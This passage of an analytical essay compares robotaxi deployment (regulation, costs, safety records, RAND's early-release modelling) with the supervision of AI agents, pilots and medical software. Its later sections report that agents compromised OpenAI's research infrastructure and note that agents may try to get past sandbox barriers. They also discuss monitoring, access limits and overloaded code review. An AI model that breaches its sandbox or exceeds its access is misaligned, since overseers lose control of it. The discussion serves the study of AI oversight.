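| June 2025 | 46.4 million | 46.3 million | 3.2 million |
| December 2025 | 68.6 million | 91.4 million | 10.7 million |
| June 2026 | 92.1 million | 149.5 million | 21.1 million |

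California, with its three permits, caught up with Arizona by mid-2025 and then moved well ahead. Texas is the clearer case because it had let companies remove the driver since 2017, yet seven years later Waymo had driven only 14,000 driverless miles in Austin. Waymo opened to the public in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio only in early 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo's Expansion Is Leaving Tesla In The Dust* (2026).

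Arizona was permissive throughout, but Waymo drove at least 14 times as far in Phoenix between January 2023 and June 2024 as it had in all the years before, so something other than permission must have changed.

These comparisons can't show that California's rules had no effect. They cover three states and mostly one company, which is based in California and had good commercial reasons to expand there. Without the permit requirements, California might have pulled ahead sooner. Its rules may also have slowed deployment in Arizona, if Waymo designed its cars and gathered its evidence to satisfy the stricter state. The mileage is good evidence against the claim that permits were the main reason nobody had a large fleet before 2023, but it doesn't show whether they delayed deployment in San Francisco by six months or two years.

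### Same law, different speeds

Tesla and Waymo have both operated in Austin under the same state law and courts. In February 2026, Fox News' *The robotaxi price war has started. Here's everything you need to know* put Tesla's fleet there at roughly 31 cars. It also described a tester who took 42 trips, all with a safety monitor aboard. By then, Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles in the city with nobody at the wheel. In California, too, only three of the many companies that have tested self-driving cars have received a permit for driverless deployment.

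The price of the car also doesn't easily explain the gap in Austin. Tesla's camera-only car is much cheaper, so Tesla should have been ahead if hardware costs were the main problem. Liability is harder to rule out, because Tesla had lost the Benavides case six months earlier and may have been more nervous than Waymo about another crash. But the simplest explanation is that Waymo's system was ready for those streets sooner and Waymo had more evidence that it was ready.

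A car's readiness is hard to separate from its maker's ability to prove it. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) noted that there was no standard way to define the safety of an automated vehicle, so a company with a good car in 2020 could not know how much evidence would be enough. Waymo's record suggests that this mattered. The company reported 91 per cent fewer serious injuries than human drivers would have caused over its first 96 million driverless miles, and 95 per cent fewer over 271 million miles. If its cars were nearly that good from the start, they were safe on those streets well before anyone could demonstrate it.

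But Waymo chose those streets, and its later trouble with floods and freeway roadworks shows that its technology was still immature elsewhere. A company that expands slowly can build a good record by avoiding the places where its cars would do badly.

### When governments were the brake

China offers the best evidence that regulation can stop a working fleet from growing. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled on the streets of Wuhan. The authorities then stopped issuing new permits to any company, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which relied on unnamed sources. Companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or enter new cities. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide could keep running their existing cars but couldn't expand, even though the fault was in Baidu's system. In July, San Vicente (2026) reported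 in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that permits had resumed.

Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. Both freezes lasted only months, and the world's robotaxi fleet still more than doubled in 2025. China's government therefore had a large effect on when companies could expand, but a much smaller effect on how long the technology took to develop.

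Concerns about jobs have stopped Waymo in American cities too. In New York City its permit requires a trained specialist behind the wheel. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow driverless services in the rest of the state because the legislature didn't support it (Fox News, *New York halts robotaxi expansion plan*). Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions. In November a bill to allow driverless cars in Washington, D.C., stalled in committee amid arguments over jobs and public safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*).

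This comparison is stronger than the one between Arizona and California because Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in 10 other metropolitan areas. New York has harder traffic and more snow than most of them, so Waymo might have needed another year of testing there anyway. But better safety evidence won't resolve a union's worries about wages. Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024), in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, estimate that replacing taxis with robotaxis would eliminate 57 to 76 per cent of frontline jobs, though the remaining jobs would tend to pay more.

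### What a safety driver adds to a mile

The driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, according to the IEA. A robotaxi with a safety driver still has that cost, and its owner must also pay for sensors and computers.

A safety driver paid $30 an hour in a car averaging 15 mph costs $2 a mile. Waymo takes in $15 to $17 a trip, according to City News Service's *China's Robotaxi 'Profit Milestone' Depends on How You Calculate It*. Its cars drive about 10 miles for each ride, including miles without passengers, so it earns roughly $1.50 to $1.70 a mile. Safety drivers alone would cost Waymo more than it earns, even before the cost of the car.

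The table compares that $2 with other costs. The vehicle prices come from the IEA, and the staffing figures are the rough ones used earlier for Waymo's assistants and depots.

| Cost | Assumption | Per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | $30 an hour at 15 mph | $2.00 |
| Depot staff | 980 people at $29 an hour | 28 cents |
| Waymo's current vehicle | $70,000, lasting five years | 20 cents |
| Remote assistants | 70 on duty at $30 an hour | 9 cents |
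| Baidu's vehicle, driven as much as Waymo's | $30,000, lasting five years | 9 cents |

Waymo's first commercial robotaxi cost more than $100,000, and cheaper vehicles have since saved the company about 9 cents a mile. Removing the driver saved more than 20 times as much. Doubling the number of cars per remote assistant would save only another 4 to 5 cents a mile. Kaplan and colleagues likewise find that staffing strongly affects costs when each worker handles only a few vehicles, but that companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly.

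Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis* (2019) reported an estimate by Ashley Nunes and Kristen Hernandez that a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost three times as much per mile as owning an older car. They thought it could compete only if remote operators earned well below the minimum wage. At Waymo's staffing levels, even well-paid assistants cost little, which undercuts that objection. Their other point, that robotaxis would spend too much time without passengers, still matters. Kaplan and colleagues found that the share of time a car is in use and its yearly mileage affect competitiveness more than anything else.

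Chinese figures show the same effect with cheaper labour. *无人驾驶出租车开始盈利，人类司机不会“毕业”* (AutocarMax, 2026), a self-published column, quotes a broker's estimates for Baidu's cars. Labour falls by two-thirds, from 230 yuan (about $34) a day per car in the fifth generation to 77 yuan in the sixth. This fits a change from one person per car to one for every three cars, the ratio in the national guidance. The sixth-generation car almost breaks even, earning 288 yuan a day against total costs of 294. With one person per car it would lose about 159 yuan a day, and with one for every ten cars it would make a profit of about 48.

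A company can cover the cost of each car and still lose money. Pony.ai covers that cost in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to IMO (2026), a mobility institute at the University of St. Gallen. But companies also have to pay for research and development, on which WeRide spent 1.4 billion yuan in 2025, more than nine times its robotaxi revenue. BCG, a consultancy, puts current operating costs at $5 to $10 per kilometre (about $8 to $16 a mile), which is higher than the table's figure, presumably because BCG includes many costs that the table leaves out. It estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles to break even, while Waymo had about 4,500 in November 2026.

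Proving that the cars were safe was also expensive. Driving the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's simplest test would cost $550 million in safety drivers' wages alone. Alphabet, Waymo's owner, could afford that, but most companies could not.

### Which explanation fits which years

Until about 2020, immature technology slowed deployment the most. Companies could barely use the permission that Texas and Arizona offered, and projects in both the United States and China kept people in their cars to supervise.

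From 2020 to 2024, the need to prove the cars were safe probably slowed deployment about as much as the limits of the technology did. Waymo had cars that could drive in parts of Phoenix without anyone aboard, but it expanded slowly while it collected evidence. Regulation added some delay in California, mainly after Cruise's crash in 2023. Companies also had little reason to hurry, because the cars were expensive and early services earned little.

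Since 2025 the main obstacle to deployment has varied by place. In New York and Washington it is politics, and in China it was a permit freeze for part of 2026. On American freeways it is again the technology, since California imposed its ban after Waymo's cars kept driving into roadworks. For companies far behind Waymo, readiness and money probably still matter more than permits.

Liability doesn't seem to have been the main thing slowing robotaxis in any of these periods. It probably mattered more for private cars, where legal responsibility moves to the maker while a Level 3 system is driving. The IEA describes carmakers turning away from Level 3 towards more capable Level 2 systems, which leave that responsibility with the driver. But it also mentions the cost of backup systems and the differences between national rules, so liability is only part of the reason for that shift.

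### The cost of waiting

Caution can lead to more deaths if the cars that companies hold back are safer than the people who drive instead. In *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND report, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared letting consumers use automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its scenarios. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035, and account for 80 per cent of American miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The cars are then adopted faster and account for 80 per cent of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

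Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, varying factors such as how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. In every scenario, early release saved more lives in the long run. In the short run, it did so in "nearly all conditions", according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

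The first cars would save very few of those lives. American roads killed about 37,000 people in 2016. If automated cars drove 5 per cent of the miles and were 10 per cent safer, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year. If they drove 80 per cent of the miles and were 90 per cent safer, they would prevent more than 26,000. The argument for early release therefore depends on whether it would bring the later, much safer cars sooner.

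Kalra and Groves assumed that widespread use would make self-driving cars improve faster, because cars learn from experience and a large fleet gets more of it. They found that waiting would do little harm only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Waymo's cars have since come close to improving that way. The company reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, after driving less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year. This doesn't refute the RAND report, which modelled consumer cars, while Waymo's cars have remote assistants and keep to limited areas. But it makes a 20-year wait for much safer cars look far too long.

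Waymo's crash figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from its own caution. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or about 3.1 fewer per million miles. If today's fleet had been on the road a year earlier, it would have driven about 208 million more miles and avoided some 640 injury crashes. At the national rate, only about two people would have died over that distance with human drivers. The harm would be far greater if a year's delay now also delayed by a year the point at which such cars did most of the driving.

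### Three replies to the case for early release

Self-driving cars don't necessarily get safer after release. Nearly five years after Waymo opened its service to the public, a software update caused its cars to start passing stopped school buses. A company that releases a car only 10 per cent safer than human drivers has little margin for a mistake like that, and it would need billions of miles of driving to find out whether the car was safer at all.

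A bad early record can also close the market. Cruise lost its permits after one crash and never reopened its robotaxi service, and Baidu's stalled cars stopped expansion across China. Kalra herself warned that a backlash "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. (Her husband was then president of Nuro, a self-driving company he had co-founded. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.)

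RAND's two scenarios give a sense of how much this risk matters. Suppose a backlash after an early release would cut the lives saved by 2070 to 290,000, half the number saved by waiting. The chance of a backlash would have to exceed 64 per cent before a 20-year wait saved more lives on average:

(1,100,000 − 580,000) / (1,100,000 − 290,000) ≈ 64%

If every year of delay led to the same number of deaths, a two-year wait would lead to about 52,000. The wait would be worthwhile if it removed a backlash risk of just over 6 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how someone could reject RAND's long wait and still favour a year or two of extra testing.

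The third reply is that robotaxi passengers choose to take the risk, but pedestrians don't. Suppose human drivers would kill 80 people in cars and 20 on foot. A new system that killed 60 in cars and 30 on foot would save ten lives overall, but pedestrians could fairly object. But nobody agrees to share the road with drunk drivers either, and Waymo's cars have injured far fewer pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers predicts. The objection was much stronger in 2018, when nobody had such a record.

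Waymo was probably right to start slowly. A faster start would have prevented few deaths while the fleet was small, and Cruise's experience suggests how much Waymo could have lost. The same reasoning is a much weaker argument for keeping a specialist in every Waymo car in New York indefinitely. The city could reasonably ask for a year of local testing in snow and heavy traffic, but the main justification for a longer delay would have to be protecting taxi drivers' livelihoods.

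## What carries over to the supervision of other systems?

Railways, airlines and clinics have also had to decide whether a machine still needs a person to supervise it. Some metros have run without drivers for decades, and American clinics can use software that diagnoses an eye disease without a doctor, but European airliners still need two pilots. Companies whose AI systems write code, do research and operate computers now face the same decision.

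### What replaced the person in three other fields

Lille's driverless metro opened in 1983. Its trains run on their own track, and doors along the platform edge open only when a train has stopped there. These barriers keep children off the line, so the engineers didn't have to build software to recognise them. Automatic signalling keeps the trains apart, and staff in a control room handle breakdowns. Few roads can be closed off like this, though Japan's first driverless permit went to carts on a former railway line.

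Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for two hours or more of the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on the idea and concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show that it was as safe as flying with two pilots. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency had been studying the question since 2021.

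The second pilot does several jobs that are hard to replace. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites a simulation in which pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Existing sensors are less reliable at detecting this, especially if the pilot is confused rather than unconscious. Pilots also check each other's decisions. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone picked the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the other pilot came back.

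EASA put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to let pilots fly alone. It did not find that flying alone was dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems that would help the lone pilot, so nobody could judge how well those systems worked. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but on the present evidence it agrees with EASA.

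In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the pictures. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected about 87 per cent of those whose disease needed a referral and correctly cleared about 91 per cent of the others.

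Three safeguards replaced the doctor who would have read the pictures: the software answered only a narrow question, it was tested in a trial, and patients could be referred to a specialist. The maker also accepted liability for the diagnosis, so a family doctor would not have to answer for the software's mistakes. The disease usually develops slowly, so a test a year later may catch a case the software missed, whereas a self-driving car has to detect a pedestrian in time to avoid a collision.

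A software company can build something like a closed track by running an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, on an isolated computer. Unlike a train behind platform doors, an agent may try to get round the barrier, so the barrier has to hold even when getting past it would help the agent finish its task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

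### What people have concluded from cars

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, called for regulation of remote assistance after San Francisco's power cut. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors and that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. She also argued that statistical guesses are a poor substitute for judgement, that models need constant maintenance, and that a machine can cause trouble for everyone around it by stopping.

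Her example for maintenance is a crash in March 2023, when a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the length of an ordinary bus, and it rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. A coding agent could make the same kind of mistake if it had learned an old version of a programming tool and ignored an error message from the new one.

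Some of her other evidence is out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but by the end of 2024 Waymo's overall rate of reportable crashes was 68 per cent below the human rate. A system can evidently fail unpredictably and still have a good average safety record. Waymo's later trouble with school buses and closed freeway lanes fits her argument better.

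*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) warned against treating an impressive demonstration as a substitute for testing. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, reached a similar view from inside the industry. In October 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had taken a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 and thought the product was close.

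Karpathy calls the work that followed a "march of nines". His impression, which is not a measurement, is that each nine takes the same effort, so getting from 90 to 99 per cent reliability is as much work as getting from 99 to 99.9. His team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years. At that pace, a system that fails once in ten attempts would take roughly 8 to 13 years to reach one failure in a million. He thinks serious software needs high reliability too, because a single mistake could leak the personal data of millions of people.

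In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars to argue that AI will spread over decades. They describe a loop in which better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data and then better software. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. Cars took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for a public road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same slow pace wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

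Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the market has rewarded safety, since Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while Cruise closed and Uber sold its self-driving unit. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a handful of companies, and Waymo also had a very rich owner. They themselves give social media as a counterexample, because its harms are much harder to trace to a product than a car crash is.

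### Why software might spread faster

Patel raised several objections with Karpathy. He said a human driver goes about 400,000 miles, or seven years, between mistakes, and a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to match that. (The two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year.) Most coding mistakes hurt nobody, and a programmer can undo them.

Patel also pointed out that self-driving companies spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have to some extent. Giving such a model a new job might then be like sending a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that he wasn't sure how much of this ability the models already have, and that software engineering is far broader than driving.

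The best evidence of fast adoption comes from one company that makes customer-support software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged. The share of pull requests the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent, and output per active developer doubled in ten months.

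Waymo took about 11 years to get from its first road tests to a public service without safety drivers. The software company was an unusually easy case, however, because it had no limit on spending for AI tools and a lot of new code. In its older code, the gain was about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance. Even in the newer code, developers needed months of practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Whether this company is a counterexample depends on how consequential its code is. They could reasonably reply that a fault in customer-support software is much less serious than a car failing to detect a pedestrian. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but says they understate AI's impact.

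Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies a more basic disagreement about what drives AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress depends on feedback from real use, whereas in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. A car company has to improve its product on public roads, but an AI company can do a good deal of AI research without exposing the public to each experiment. If that kind of research matters most, the history of cars is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve, though it may still be a good guide to how people should supervise it.

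### Good supervised results do not predict unsupervised ones

OpenAI says its agents became more successful between January and July 2026 at tasks its researchers gave them. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Suppose agents succeeded at 60 tasks out of 100, with help on 35 of those 60. Without help, they would have succeeded at between 25 and 60, depending on how many of the 35 required it.

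This is the same problem as with disengagements, because a researcher, like a safety driver, may step in when the system would have succeeded alone. OpenAI could check whether the help was needed much more easily than a car company can, by rerunning a sample of the tasks without it. Its figures also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and an AI classifier judged the rest, so even the supervised success rate is approximate.

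Medicine provides a clearer example. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool was partly detecting that a doctor had noticed the sepsis, so the validation counted cases that doctors had already caught as the tool's successes.

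The eye test trial avoided this by comparing the software's answers with those of experts whose readings the software had not used. EASA's plan for new cockpit technology is harder to assess. The agency wants evidence that the technology helps in normal two-pilot flights before anyone considers flying with fewer pilots. That is a sensible first step, because technology that fails with two pilots aboard shouldn't go any further. But success would only show how it performs when a second pilot is there to catch its mistakes. Someone would have to test the lone pilot separately, presumably in a simulator.

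This lesson seems to carry over well. It matters most when the company can't tell which successes depended on the person.

### Watchers get worse as systems improve

A safety driver misses errors partly because there is too little to do. Code reviewers at the company studied by He and colleagues had too much to do, as the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The table applies the study's rates to a starting count of 100 pull requests, so the later figures are approximate.

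| What happened to the pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The company responded by expanding its use of AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19 per cent of pull requests to 84 per cent by the end.

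This doesn't show that people became worse at spotting errors in the code they read, since a reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong. The reviewers also don't seem to have approved AI's work without checking it. After the target took effect, AI-authored changes got about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developers, and were about as likely to have a human reviewer.

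The quality figures don't settle the question either. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that thinner review did not let through much more bad code. But people undo a change only when they notice a fault, and fewer people were looking. The company could measure its reviewers directly by planting known faults in a sample of changes and removing any the reviewers missed before the code goes live. Bainbridge warned that deliberate errors would make plant operators distrust the system, but this is less of a concern with code reviewers, who are already supposed to distrust the code.

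Overload is likely to spread. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Even if researchers did nothing but watch, they could give each hour of an agent's work only about 19 minutes of attention. The evidence from software therefore suggests that people examine a smaller share of the work as the system produces more, whether or not they get worse at examining it, which is a slightly different lesson from the one about cars.

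### Help on request needs a system that knows when it is unsure

A pilot who has just woken up can be groggy for up to 35 minutes, an effect called sleep inertia. Rutten and colleagues warn that pilots judge this grogginess inaccurately and may overestimate how well they can perform. They also doubt that a fixed waiting time would solve this, because few pilots would sit still in an emergency while a colleague struggled. A pilot who has a stroke may be unable to ask for help. In both cases, the other pilot is valuable because they can step in without being asked.

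Epic's sepsis software has the same weakness. It raised too many alerts and still missed most sepsis cases. Changing the threshold for alerts, or for a robotaxi's requests for help, can't fix a system whose confidence has little to do with whether it is right.

Cummings wrote that large language models cannot assess whether their estimates are good enough. This is probably too strong, since even an imperfect confidence score can be useful. Remote assistance would do little for robotaxis if their uncertainty estimates were random. But she is right that a system can't request help with an error it doesn't detect. Even when a system asks at the right time, the remote assistant can give a wrong answer, as happened with the school bus in Austin.

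OpenAI's figures on intervention don't separate cases in which the agent asked for help from those in which a researcher noticed a problem. That distinction would be more useful than the total. A company might safely let agents work alone until they asked for help if they requested most of it, but if researchers noticed most of the problems, removing the researchers would remove the help too.

Agents also create a problem that requests for help can't solve. A car requests help when its software can't tell whether a lane is open, but an agent could be certain how to get into a system it has no permission to enter. The agents that compromised OpenAI's infrastructure may not have been unsure of anything. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring, which doesn't rely on agents to report themselves.

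### Autonomy should be limited by domain and easy to withdraw

Autonomy can be withdrawn only as quickly as a replacement can be ready to take over. For example, under the manufacturers' plan for flying with one pilot, the lone pilot would fly only during the cruise, with the automatic flight controls on, no serious faults and no bad weather ahead. If any of these conditions changed, the crew would have to wake the other pilot. That pilot might need half an hour to become fully alert, and the pilot flying would have more work than usual in the meantime.

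Waymo could put specialists back behind the wheel for its freeway tests because it still employed them. A software company that lets its reviewers go, or leaves them unfamiliar with most of the code, might find it much harder to return to human review. At the software company in the study, people still commented on 21 per cent of changes, and the company could presumably have raised that share again by accepting less output.

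Access is easier to restrict in software than on roads. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives a program access only to what it needs. An agent without a password for the payroll system can't easily change anyone's salary. Waymo had no equivalent way to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, and they entered some even after the company had narrowed their operational design domain to avoid them. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention circuit breakers, which halt an activity automatically when it crosses a limit. Stock markets adopted new ones after a sudden crash in 2010.

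OpenAI's response in the summer of 2026 combined both kinds of restriction. It restored its training service with tighter limits and paused one type of training on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and allowed the model to run only in more secure research environments.

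The computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in the following week. Its allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent, which is a good result if the danger was specific to Astra but a poor one if the purpose was to slow all research.

The cars' record supports limits of this kind, which seem easier to enforce in software. But the company has to decide in advance what would trigger a restriction, and keep someone available who can do the work when one takes effect.

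### Incident reports need a count of exposure

In 2023, Cummings linked AI in American cars to at least 25 deaths and cited 758 complaints about Teslas that braked for no apparent reason. Those numbers justified an investigation, but without knowing how many miles the software had driven, no one could tell from them whether it was more dangerous than a human driver.

In the study of the software company, the answer depends heavily on what the incidents are divided by. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. The number of such changes per developer rose 1.4-fold, according to the study's model, while the number of all changes per developer rose 1.8-fold. Across the whole company, which was producing three times as many changes, the number that undid earlier ones probably more than doubled. A manager judging the quality of the code would want the rate per change, but a customer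 would care more about how many faults reached the product.

He and colleagues warn that growth can lower the share of changes that undo earlier ones. Suppose 2 per cent of changes are faulty and developers undo them three months later. If output doubles in that time, the company will compare the faults from the earlier, smaller batch with the current, larger one, and the rate will appear to be 1 per cent although the code is no better. Car companies have less of this problem because a crash happens on the same day as the driving that caused it.

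A report has to state its units, even well-known ones. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation among older airline pilots is about one in a million, but they don't give a period in that conclusion. For a pilot who flies 800 hours a year, a chance of one in a million per flight hour would be 800 times as high as one in a million per year.

Agents don't yet have a standard equivalent of the mile. A company could report incidents per task, per hour of agent work or per action, but any of these rates could be misleading. An agent could do more damage in one hour with access to a bank's payment system than in 1,000 hours of summarising documents. The most useful count would separate hours by what the agent had access to, much as a good mileage report would separate freeways from city streets. Ten incidents in 10,000 hours with access to live systems would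 be alarming, but ten in 10 million hours might not be, depending on what happened.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

A car can usually stop, which makes both asking for help and withdrawing autonomy much safer. But stopping can be dangerous. In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, and the other car hit it. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, which is one reason its second pilot has to be close by.

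A coding agent can pause more easily than a car, and it won't block an ambulance by stopping. However, pausing doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Developers can restore old code in minutes, but nobody can recall customers' data once it has leaked. The lesson about revocable autonomy is therefore weaker when an agent's actions are permanent. A person has to approve those actions beforehand, which brings back the problem of reviewers having too much to read.

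Driving is also a narrow task. A company can describe a car's domain by roads, speeds and weather, even if its cars sometimes leave it. An agent that "does research" might write code and then email a stranger. That makes it much harder to grant autonomy by domain, and a good record in one kind of work is weaker evidence of how the agent will do in another. Limits on access help, but they restrict which tools and data an agent can use, not how it uses them. An agent allowed to send email can send a helpful message or a disastrous one.

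Waymo can compare its crashes with those of human drivers because police and insurers have counted such crashes for decades. Few companies know how often their own programmers introduce a serious fault per 1,000 changes, or how often employees with passwords misuse them. With an exposure count for agents, companies could therefore tell whether the agents were improving, but not whether they were safer than the people they replaced, which weakens the lesson about incident reports. Companies could make some comparison possible by measuring their staff's error rates now, before AI does most of the work. It may be too late for a clean comparison at the software company in the study, where AI already writes about nine in ten changes.

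The most important difference may be that software is easy to copy. Waymo had to build or buy every car, and it had only about 4,500 in November 2026, six years after it opened to the public. This limited the harm from its early mistakes. An AI company can give a new model to millions of people in a day, so a fault could do years' worth of damage before the first incident report arrives. Cars had to expand city by city, but software will be released gradually only if a company or a regulator insists on it.

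The lesson about supervised results also applies less to agents, because a company can copy an agent cheaply and collect unsupervised results much faster. Ten thousand copies could work through a very large set of test tasks overnight, with no supervisor and nobody at risk. The company would still have to show that the tests resembled the real work, as it would with any simulator.

The software company could also use copies of its AI model to review code, which would ease the shortage of reviewers. It already relies on AI to review most of its changes. But copies of the model that wrote the code may share its blind spots, so even a thousand of them could miss the same fault.
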